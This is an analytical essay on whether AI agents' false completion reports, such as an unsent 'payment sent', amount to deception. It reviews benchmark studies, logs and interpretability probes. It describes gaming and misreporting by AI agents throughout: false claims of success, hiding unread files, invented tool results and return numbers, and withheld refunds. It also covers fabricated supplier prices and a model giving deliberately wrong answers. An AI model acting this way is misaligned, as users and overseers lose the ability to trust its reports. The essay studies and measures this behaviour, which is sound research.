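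The remaining difference is when the agent has to adapt. In Sahbane and colleagues' experiments, it adapts during training. If that counts, an agent that learned to write "payment sent" from misled raters could intend to mislead, since different raters would have taught it something else. Perhaps the firefly would also qualify, given enough generations. Requiring the agent to adapt within a single session is closer to what people usually mean by an intention, and far fewer agents would qualify. An agent might qualify if it told the truth after reading that the buyer would close the invoice regardless.

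The approach also has practical limits. Both games in the paper have a single round, and the researchers fixed the target's policy in advance. Their software checks for deception by trying every possible setting, which may be impossible for an agent that can read any email and write any sentence. An investigator also wouldn't have a table of a real agent's payoffs.

### Whether a language model can meet the conditions

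*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes two ways of applying the word "deception" to AI systems. Researchers can weaken the definition so that it doesn't require a mind, as behavioral definitions do, or they can look for states in the system that are, or work like, beliefs and intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether the second approach can succeed.

Supporters of dispositional theories are the most optimistic that AI systems can have beliefs and goals. In an appendix to their survey, Park and colleagues argue that today's systems may have both. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. If beliefs and goals best explain a system's behavior, that is evidence that it has them. For example, the goal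 of winning the game explained why CICERO blamed its absence on a phone call with its girlfriend. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers a related theory, interpretationism, on which beliefs and intentions are patterns in a system's overall behavior and need not match any particular internal state.

On this view, the buyer could learn what its agent believes from what the agent does next. An agent that reports "payment sent" and then leaves the $40,000 out of its forecast of available cash is acting as though the money has gone. If it instead plans to spend the same $40,000 next week, it is acting as though the money is still there.

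Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is more appropriate to speak of belief when the system around a model is more sophisticated. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he calls it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare language model, which is completely passive until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot is a little closer to having beliefs, but still not close enough. An agent that requests payments and reads the results does more than a chatbot, so talk of its beliefs should need fewer caveats.

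Representational theories are more demanding because they require internal states that stand for things in the world. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Park and colleagues also discuss, beliefs and desires are states that can be evaluated against the world, cause behavior, and mostly follow the generalizations of everyday psychology. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the key conditions of several theories of representation. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world but points out that not every representation is a belief, even in creatures that have beliefs. Beliefs have their own standards of correctness. A person can represent a payment by imagining it, planning it or hoping for it, and none of these is a mistake if the payment never happens. An agent that has just read an invoice could represent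 "payment sent" as the next step in its task without believing the step is complete.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It holds that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth, and that researchers who can't show both by experiment should be cautious about using mental language. The caution is sensible, but the definition is stricter than D2 because it excludes the case of Michael, who had no accurate representation of the bridge.

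Shanahan and others argued in 2023 that a chatbot's behavior is better understood as role-play than as an expression of its own mental states. Researchers have since developed this into a "persona selection model", on which a model keeps selecting the character that best fits the context. If so, the agent may write "payment sent" because it is playing a reliable bookkeeper, who would write that at the end of the day. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares such models to actors and novelists, who knowingly say false things but expect the audience to know that they are fiction. In one test, a prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret agent covering up a security breach, and then a user playing the president asked about the breach. The model's reply began with stage directions about snapping to attention. This looks like someone writing a scene, so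 it would be strange to say that the model was trying to fool a president.

Park and colleagues reply that role-play makes little difference, because a system can learn to adopt deceptive roles. Role-play by an agent also differs from theater, because an audience knows it is watching a play, while a buyer reading a payment report doesn't know that the agent is playing a role. Mahon notes in his entry that even an actor can lie by delivering a line if he means the audience to take it as true. Role-play therefore excuses the agent only if it takes the reader to know about the pretense, in whatever sense it takes anything to be true.

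In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and measured its reaction to false claims that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible ether transmits light. They used "truth probes", which are simple classifiers they trained on the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. On the probes' scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

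A role can be shallow or deep depending on how developers create it. Training the model on answers in character made it adopt the persona almost perfectly, but raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs 14.2% of the time. Prompting also changed what the model said without much changing what it represented. A deeper form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs 62.3% of the time.

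This result weakens the defense that a model was only playing a role. If the model still represents its lines as false, it may meet the belief half of D1 while producing them. But the test used historical and scientific claims that the model had learned long before, whereas a payment is an event in a single session. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

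Some prompts may change what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that after Gemini was told it was Qwen, a rival model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it was very hard to make it say otherwise. After less plausible prompts, such as those telling the model it was a secret agent, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. The paper concludes that the Qwen prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its false statement may have been honest. The two studies used different methods, but their results may differ for a simpler reason. A model has plenty of stored evidence about the ether and much less about its own name. Its only evidence about whether the buyer paid this invoice today is in its context, so a false sentence in the instructions could quite easily give an agent a false belief about the payment.

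The most skeptical position is that a model's output has no meaning. The linguist Emily Bender and her coauthors argued in 2021 that meaning requires a connection to the physical world, which models trained only on text lack, and called such models "stochastic parrots". *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. The paper accepts that people can still form true beliefs from the output, and presumably they can form false ones in the same way.

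One reply is that the intentions can belong to people rather than the AI agent. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes automated messages from a bank to a father and son, both called Samuel. Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind, because the bank and its customers share a practice of using names this way. Likewise, "payment sent" has an established meaning between businesses, whether a person or a program types it.

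Another reply applies the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that words have functions and are about the world when they perform those functions by matching it. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that a model's words can be about the world in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) responds that even if he is right, this does not settle whether the model matches its words to the world intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

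These replies make it plausible that the agent's report has a meaning, but they don't show that the agent intends to convey anything by it. The agent's intention matters more for deception, because someone can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag to make a thief think that the house will be empty. The premise that models lack intentions is therefore a much bigger threat to D1 and D2 than the conclusion that their words are meaningless. If models lack intentions, no agent deceives anyone under either definition, whatever its log contains.

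### D1 and D2 applied to the five reports

Suppose instead that agents can have beliefs and intentions, at least in the dispositional sense. If the agent in each case reports to the buyer that the payment went out, the two definitions give these answers:

| Case | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call | Deception if the agent believed the error and meant the buyer to believe otherwise | Also deception if the agent formed no view but meant the buyer to believe the report |
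| No call | Not if the report was a confabulation | Deception if the agent meant the buyer to believe the report |
| Withheld payment | Deception if the recorded reasoning is reliable | Same |
| Wrong confirmation | No deception | No deception |
| Instructed statement | Not toward the manager who knew | Not toward that manager |

The error message from the failed call was in the agent's context, but that doesn't prove the agent believed it. It might have assumed the software would retry the transfer successfully, in which case it made an honest mistake like Steffi's. Even an agent that believed the error might not have meant to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a test in which a user asked for the single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, claiming to need it to build a biological weapon. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter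 and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to trick the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Similarly, an agent might put "payment sent" in a required status field and mention the error further down. It would have written something it believed was false, but probably without intending the buyer to believe it.

The withheld payment is the clearest case under both definitions. According to the same paper, labels based on recorded reasoning are sound for current models when the reasoning states an intent to deceive, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. But in its reasoning, this agent decides to tell the *supplier* that it has sent the money, so an investigator would have to infer that it also meant to mislead the buyer. That inference is reasonable if the buyer would have released the payment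 on learning the truth, and weaker if the agent thought the buyer would approve of the delay.

In the wrong confirmation, the agent is in Steffi's position. It would have reported a failure if the bank had reported one, so by the behavioral test it believes that the payment went through. Someone who thinks that agents have no beliefs has to explain this case differently. D2 requires that the deceiver *not believe* the statement, and anything without beliefs, even the stuck fuel gauge, meets that condition automatically. On this view, all five cases satisfy the belief half of D2, and only the lack of intent keeps the wrong confirmation from being deception.

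If a manager tells an AI agent to report something the manager knows is false, and a bookkeeper believes the report, the manager has deceived the bookkeeper, even if the agent has no mind. Mahon's entry allows for lies told through things that aren't persons, such as false answers typed into a cash machine. Whether the agent also deceived the bookkeeper may depend on whether the manager's wording gave it a reason to believe the statement. "We paid this morning, please confirm" gives it a reason, while "say that we paid" does not.

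An agent that reports a payment without calling the payment tool may have represented the payment as not made, which satisfies the belief half of D1. It may instead have misread "payment due today" on the invoice as a record of payment, which would be an honest mistake. Or it may have had no view, as Michael had none about the bridge, and produced the sentence to fill a gap. This confabulation fails D1, because the agent didn't believe that the report was false, but it meets the "does not believe it" half of D2. The behavioral test supports this, since an agent that writes "payment sent" without checking would have written it whether or not the payment had been made.

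These definitions also require intent. Michael set out to convince Gertrude, but an agent finishing a familiar sequence of invoice, payment and report may not be trying to convince anyone. Researchers could test for intent by running the same task many times and telling the agent in half of the runs that the buyer will close the invoice whatever the report contains. If the agent falsely writes "payment sent" equally often in both halves, the report probably doesn't depend on its effect on the buyer, and there is little sign of intent. If the agent is more truthful when the buyer will close the invoice anyway, it was probably writing "payment sent" to get the invoice closed. The instructions should mention accuracy equally in both halves, or the agent might be more careful in one of them.

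Even then, the result would depend on how much intent D2 requires. The agent must intend the buyer to believe the report, whether or not it intends that belief to be *false*. If an agent has any aims at all, it may have a standing aim that readers believe what it writes. If this is enough, D2 counts nearly every confabulated report that someone believes as deception. If D2 instead requires an effort to persuade the buyer about this payment, it excludes most confabulated reports. The bridge example favors the stricter reading, because Michael *convinces* Gertrude rather than just mentioning the bridge in passing. An agent would come closer to that if the buyer asked whether it was sure and it replied, again without checking, that the bank had confirmed the transfer. But that reply could also be a confabulation.

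## What studies of false completion reports measure

Researchers can show fairly easily that an agent's report was false by comparing it with a record of what the agent did. It is harder to show that the agent internally represented the report as false, or that it meant someone to believe it, and many studies don't test for either. The studies' percentages are also hard to compare, because some are shares of failed tasks and others are shares of all runs or of all complaints. A higher figure in one study therefore doesn't mean its agents were less honest.

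### Failed tasks that agents reported as done

Advani measured false success, or false claims of completion, in two sets of recorded runs. The larger set comes from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests such as refunds and flight changes, and software checks whether the database is correct at the end. Eight families of models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classified as unclear.

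| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success (% of failures) | Honest failure (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

Most runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. The share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged across models from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

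The telecom figure is low, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain with such a customer and had just 15 false successes. Telecom agents may also have made false claims mid-conversation and withdrawn them when the customer objected, which a count based on last messages would miss.

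In a hand check of 200 failures, human labels matched 91.5% of the automatic ones. A run fails if the database differs from the target in any way, so an agent that truthfully reported cancelling a booking it should have left alone could count as a false success.

The second set comes from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for shopping, email and payments. The agents ended a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody had to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. It excludes two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" whenever they finished, and 3,120 runs that ended without a status.

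The AppWorld runs show more about what agents did before they made a false claim. Advani trained simple classifiers on the sequence of calls in each run. The strongest signs of false success were repeated lookups, for example of transactions in the payment app Venmo, with no call that changed anything. The strongest signs of honest failure included repeated attempts at a change, such as placing an Amazon order two or three times. Agents that had only looked things up were therefore more likely to claim success falsely than agents that had tried to make a change and failed. Sethi and colleagues' lookup tests fit this pattern, since agents rarely answered dishonestly when the error status was readable.

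If payment agents behave the same way, more of their false reports probably involve no call than a failed call. That would make intention-based definitions harder to apply, because a log without an error message contains little evidence of what the agent believed.

Advani's counts show that agents often made false statements about their work. They don't show that anyone believed the statements, since the customers were simulated. They also don't quite show that the errors lean toward one kind, as "systematic" requires, because Advani didn't count successful runs that agents reported as failures. The errors probably do lean strongly toward false claims of success. Agents falsely claimed success in 36% of failures, and if they had denied success equally often, they would have reported almost 3,000 of the 8,146 successful runs as failures, which seems unlikely.

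### Claims to have read files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested whether agents admit to skipping part of a long but feasible job. Twelve models carried out up to five file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each agent had instructions to report how it had scoped its review. Software counted a file as read if any tool result contained at least one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of runs were incomplete.

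A separate model then received the list of unread files and classified each agent's report. In incomplete runs, 52.8% of reports explicitly claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. The paper calls the first two groups "misleading". Their combined share ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The combined figure counts both explicit false claims and failures to mention unfinished work, and the models differed in how often they produced each. All of Opus 5's misleading reports were explicit false claims. Grok-4.6 made such claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the unfinished work in 65.9%. A report that omits the unfinished work may contain no false statement, so it need not be a lie. It can still be deception under the causal definition if the reader assumes the review was complete.

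The explicit claims resemble "payment sent" in the no-call case. The agent's context contains no sign that it opened the file, but also no message that it didn't. To notice the gap, the agent would have to compare the list of files with its own tool calls. The paper defines an overclaim as a statement that evidence in the agent's context contradicts, and it makes no inference about intent. An overclaim therefore shows that the agent could have found out that its statement was false, which is less than D1 requires.

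The false claims also hid missed defects that a user would care about. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and in runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file. The agent missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where it admitted that its review was incomplete, but the user then knew that some files had not been checked.

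The rates apply to demanding reviews rather than agent work in general. The researchers refined their five scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the file collections large partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behavior.

The paper suggests two possible causes of the false reports. Graders during training may have given higher scores to convincing reports because they couldn't tell whether the agent had done the work. These graders are like the raters who couldn't see the bank's records, so the habit of writing such reports would be deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's functional account. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough for agents to do everything they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only when a task became tedious. In that case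 the habit didn't mislead anyone during training, so on the same account the later false reports would be errors.

The study didn't test either explanation. The first has some support, since OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs. The fix evidently didn't carry over to long file reviews, but that result doesn't establish what caused the misleading reports.

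In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited handing parts of the job to additional agents, called subagents. Using subagents generally increased the number of files read. But when a review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports didn't disclose the gap, depending on the model. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, since a main agent can repeat a subagent's false claim without knowing it is false, much as it could repeat a bank's false confirmation.

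Developers now look for this behavior themselves and describe it in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. According to the paper, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding work. The paper doesn't quote any rates from these cards.

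### Reports and complaints from real work

Simulated tasks can't show how often false reports occur in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from randomly sampled conversations between software developers and coding agents. They found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

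The 37% figure is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim, not the share that falsely report a completed action. A claim counts as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record supports, so some unfaithful claims may be true. A single unfaithful technical explanation is enough for a report to count toward the 37%.

Yang and colleagues analyzed another 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Agents overstated what their work had achieved in 69.3% of these claims. They misreported whether or when they had taken an action, or what it changed, in only 3.8%. One agent, for example, had merged the code and passed 225 tests before it reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository. Another reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" because it had read a health check for the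 previous version. If payment agents make similar mistakes, a false report of "payment sent" may more often mean that the payment went to the wrong account or is still awaiting approval than that there was no payment at all.

Admitting an error isn't good evidence that an agent knew about it earlier. In one case, an agent said that its change would create the missing tables in a database. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its code only after that, and discovered that it had discarded every database instruction. The agent may not have known until then that its claim was false.

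In the same case, a person who restarts a server after reading that the database is fixed has probably believed the report. Behavioral definitions require this effect, and simulations can't show it. These mistakes also take up users' time. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

Complaints are a less reliable guide to frequency. The 10.3% that Mittal and colleagues assigned to "execution misrepresentation" is a share of the failures people described on Reddit. Only 4,367 of the 163,487 posts described any failure, and people choose which problems to post about. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. How often a type of failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). The users also thought the most serious failures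 were the hardest to notice. People don't complain about false reports they never discover, so complaints are likely to leave out the most successful deceptions.

### Whether the agent had already seen the problem

An agent that read an error message before reporting success is more likely to have known that its report was false. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes this timing into account. Its test turns 257 AppWorld tasks into 477 versions that put the agent under pressure, for example with an order from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. Each version has a counterpart without the pressure.

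A judging model checks what the agent told the user against what the agent had observed by that point. The result of an action in one turn counts as available to the agent only from the next turn. The judge looks for three kinds of "behavioral deception":

- Falsification is an explicit false claim that the record contradicts.
- Concealment is leaving out a relevant fact that the agent already knew, in a report that should have included it.
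- Equivocation is evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already observed.

Unlike falsification, concealment and equivocation therefore require the agent to have something close to knowledge. None of the three requires intent, and an honest report of failure doesn't count as deception.

The rates for nine models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 (472 judged runs) to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 1.7%, although the judge reached no clear verdict on about 15% of its runs. These rates come from the versions with pressure, so they don't show how much the pressure raised them.

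The results also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 had no deceptive runs here, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs in the overclaiming study. An agent may report a failed request truthfully and still be careless in reporting which files it read. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Opus 5 would falsely tell a supplier that a payment had gone out.

Three examples are close to the payment case. In the first, a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to clean up a Gmail account. The agent reached its search limit and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. If the notice about the limit was in its context, this example resembles the failed call.

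In the second, GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return an Amazon purchase. The real tool calls produced login and other errors, and no return went through. The agent invented successful tool results, including return numbers, and then reported success. If it had read the real errors before it wrote the report, there is good reason to think it had the truth available. If it wrote the invented results and the report in one go, its context then contained an apparent confirmation that it had just made up. That would look more like confabulation, even though the invented return numbers make it look like fraud.

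The third example also began with an Amazon return. Agents had to forward an email with a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The substitute is better evidence than the report alone that the agent believed the original didn't work, since it otherwise had little reason to make one. But it might have considered the substitute good enough. The agent that misled the user got the higher score for completing the task, so training on such scores could reward the behavior.

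An agent that could read an error message did not necessarily believe that the task had failed, since it may have overlooked the message or assumed that a later step had fixed the problem. An investigator can sometimes rule this out by checking what the agent did next. An agent that retries a payment after an error evidently noticed the error, but one that carries on as if nothing happened may not have.

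Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of an order matters. They took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an order at the start, and reran them with the order arriving later. When it arrived at turn 2, the agent deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. Some of this drop would probably have appeared if the researchers had repeated the original runs unchanged, because they had selected tasks in which deception had already occurred.

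The labels depend on how well a model can judge other models. Advani had five older models try to separate false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident closing messages misled them too. More careful methods do better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check each claim in a report against the record, using their list of common errors, and it found 87% of the unfaithful claims. When it was given only a one-line request to look for such claims, it found 60%. Zhang and colleagues' judge also collects claims and evidence before deciding, and it votes three times. However, the judge is Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models in the test.

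### Recorded reasoning about refunds

Unlike a list of tool calls, recorded reasoning can show an agent deciding what to do. The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the startup Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Some of the models avoided paying refunds, which looks much like the withheld payment.

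The website Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund to a customer named Bonnie after she complained about an expired Snickers bar, but never sent it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also describes refunds that the model agreed to but didn't pay. In both accounts, the model promised to send money but didn't claim to have sent it.

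If the model had already decided not to pay when it promised to pay Bonnie, it deceived her about what it was going to do. If it meant to pay and changed its mind later, it broke a promise but didn't deceive her. The published reasoning includes "Every dollar counts" and "Let me just not send it", which sounds like a decision made at the moment of payment, after the promise. It continues with "the cost of responding to more emails is higher than $3.50", which seems to be a reason to pay.

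The model's review of its year is stronger evidence. It listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, which would be a lot of refunds at $3.50 each. If the model kept promising refunds after avoiding them had become its practice, the later promises were probably insincere, even if the one to Bonnie wasn't.

Results for later models varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also behaved deceptively. It reports no instances of deception by Opus 4.8, although that model still took part in price-fixing and earned less. Claude Opus 5 then paid customers a total of $8.54 across six runs of a version in which models compete. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, the units of text that models process, because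 there was no clear penalty.

Ignoring a customer's email isn't a false report. The customer knows that no money has arrived, and unless the model promised a refund, there may be no false belief for any definition to apply to. These runs therefore show why a model might withhold money, but not that it would lie about it. They also complicate Anthropic's announcement, cited by the Japanese news site TechFeed, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among recent models. The two findings could both be true, since a model that keeps customers' money without replying to them may score well on a test of deception.

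Opus 4.6's dealings with suppliers are better evidence of deception. Inc. magazine quotes an email in which the model told a supplier that other distributors were offering much lower prices, including $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips. Andon Labs says the model made these offers up, so the email contained a false statement of fact to an outside party. If the model had no such offers in its records, the belief half of D2 is probably met. The statement was useful only if the supplier believed it, so it is stronger evidence of intent than a routine "payment sent" would be. Testing for intent would still require runs in which lying to the supplier couldn't lower the price. It is also debatable whether anyone acquired a false belief, because another AI model played the supplier.

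A model's written reasoning can mislead an investigator by seeming more innocent than its behavior. Andon Labs argues in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models want to do what their training rewarded but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they find excuses. The transcripts can't establish what models want. But if models do write such excuses, the absence of a stated plan to deceive is only weak evidence of honesty.

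The same doubt applies to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended in Advani's runs to reason that an action should have worked. This reasoning could be an excuse or a sincere mistake, and the text alone may not show which. An investigator could test this by repeating the task with a clear sign of failure in the context. An agent that was sincerely mistaken should usually change its report, while one that was making excuses might give another excuse.

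### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, used it to predict false completion reports. They avoid the word "deception" because, in their view, a record of what an agent did can't show intent. They speak instead of "completion unfaithfulness" and define it with two yes-or-no judgments:

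φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R)

Here *x* is the user's instruction, *τ* is the record of the run and *R* is the final report. The left side is 1 if the record supports that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 if it doesn't. The right side is 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies completion in the report. The condition holds only when the task is incomplete and the agent reports it as complete. An agent that uses a substitute source and says so counts as faithful. The definition doesn't cover agents that report failure after succeeding.

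Xu and colleagues gave three small open models some tasks they couldn't complete as instructed, for example because a file wouldn't open or a download wasn't available, and similar tasks they could complete. The researchers either urged the model not to give up, gave neutral instructions, or asked it to report any limitations. They excluded incomplete runs, and 940 of the remaining 3,210 were unfaithful.

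At each step they recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to write. This is a long list of numbers from one layer of the network. They joined the list from the first step, a weighted average from the last two or three steps before the report, and the list from the report itself into one longer list, *z*. They then trained a probe on *z* to estimate the probability that the run is unfaithful:

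p = σ(w · z + b)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three models, where 0.5 is again the score for guessing. The best judging models, which read the files and transcripts instead, scored between 0.83 and 0.84.

The researchers also used the probe to intervene. When the estimated risk rose above 0.5, the software prompted the agent to check its claims against what it had done. This reduced the share of unfaithful runs by an average of 40.6 percentage points across two models and three kinds of instruction. For Qwen3-8B under pressure, the share fell from 80.9% to 19.7%. Asking for honesty at the start, without using the probe, lowered that model's rate to 33.1%.

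These corrections show that the agents often had enough information to report the truth, but not that they had used it when they were about to make a false claim. Similarly, a person who finds an error when asked to double-check wasn't necessarily lying before.

The probe is also weaker evidence of belief than its accuracy suggests. It learned to separate faithful runs from unfaithful ones, and the faithful runs include both completed tasks and honest reports of failure. A high score therefore means the model's activity resembles the activity in earlier unfaithful runs. That could be because the model represents the task as incomplete, or because this kind of task often leads to false reports.

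Two results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. For both Qwen models, the probe's balance of hits and false alarms was worse when the researchers removed the first step than when they removed the report. At the first step, the agent has read its instructions but hasn't yet seen a tool fail. In Qwen3-8B's unfaithful runs, the estimated risk was also high from early on. A signal that appears before the agent has had much chance to fail is unlikely to be a belief that its eventual report is false.

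Zhang and colleagues had one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read transcripts of runs by Google's Gemini models, and trained probes on GLM's internal activity. Their probe for falsification scored 0.979. GLM hadn't written the reports, so the probe can't have detected the writer's belief. It probably detected something that any capable reader could pick up, such as a mismatch between a claim and an earlier error. A probe on the agent's own activity might detect the same thing. That would be useful evidence that the agent had registered the mismatch, but an agent could register it without believing that the report is false.

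A better test of belief would be to train the probe to tell whether a payment had gone through, using sessions in which a payment agent reported honestly, with some payments made and others not. Researchers could then apply the probe to sessions with a false "payment sent". If it indicated "not paid" while the agent was writing those words, the belief half of D1 would be much more plausible. Researchers could also change the signal that the probe detects and see whether the agent altered its plans for the $40,000. If it did, the signal would be guiding the agent's actions as a belief does.

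## What changes when the message reaches a third party

The buyer chose the agent, can open its log and can check how often its reports have been wrong. The supplier can do none of this and has only an email in the buyer's name. Neither family of definitions has a separate rule for outsiders, so the supplier's involvement can matter only through conditions the definitions already contain: a false belief, a pattern, a gain or an intention.

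### Whether anyone believes the message

Deception requires a victim who ends up with a false belief, so if nobody reads the agent's closing report in the buyer's log, the report deceives nobody, whatever the agent knew. The causal definition also counts leaving someone without a true belief, but even that doesn't easily cover an unread report, because an honest report that nobody read would have left the buyer just as ignorant.

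Real emails from agents to outsiders often don't reach anyone. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat. Over two weeks, four agents running older Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or made-up claims. But the agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Only those could have deceived anyone, and Tekofsky doesn't report what their readers believed. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited emails.

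The supplier shipped $25,000 of goods, so its belief is easier to establish. It could have checked its bank account, and Advani's telecom agents rarely made false claims to customers who could check the system themselves. But a bank transfer can take a day or more to arrive, so at first a missing payment doesn't contradict the email.

A change of reader matters most for the instructed statement, because the supplier doesn't know what the manager knew. It also matters if the buyer has learned to read this agent's "sent" as "requested", since a supplier will give the word its ordinary meaning. In both examples, the sentence misleads someone outside the company even though it misled nobody inside and the agent's beliefs and aims are the same.

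### One message or thousands

Park and colleagues count an agent as deceptive only if it causes false beliefs systematically. Sending a message outside the company doesn't by itself create such a tendency, but the outside recipient can't detect the tendency if it exists.

The invented agent described earlier wrote 942 "sent" reports, of which 45 were false. Suppose it emails each report to the supplier concerned, and each supplier receives 12 a year. If the errors are independent, about 56% of suppliers will receive no false email, 33% will receive exactly one, and 11% will receive two or more. Three quarters of the misled suppliers would therefore see what looks like an isolated mistake, while the buyer could discover from its records that the agent misreports 45% of its failed payments.

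The buyer's experience of the agent's internal reports may also be a poor guide to its emails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seemed to Tekofsky to be the most truthful agent in the AI Village, but its emails promoting a puzzle game contained invented testimonials and user numbers. An investigator looking for a pattern should therefore count messages to outsiders separately and also group them by what the agent had seen.

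### Who gains from the false belief

A false report to the buyer seldom benefits the buyer. When the same report goes to the supplier, the buyer gets more time to pay and, in this example, another $25,000 of goods. The message to the supplier fits Skyrms's account much better, because the buyer gains and the supplier loses. The supplier would probably have held back the order if it had known the payment was missing. But one shipment isn't enough to show that such messages systematically have these effects.

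How Chen and colleagues' definition applies depends on who counts as the signaler. If the agent is the signaler, what it gains is as unclear as before. If the buyer is the signaler, the gain is obvious, but the buyer gains in all five cases, including the wrong confirmation.

This is a problem for the version of the definition that compares the reader's belief with the facts. Once the supplier ships, the wrong confirmation escapes being deception only because it isn't part of a pattern. If the bank's system failed every week, an honest buyer would count as a deceiver. Comparing the reader's belief with the signaler's own belief avoids this result, which is a good reason to prefer it.

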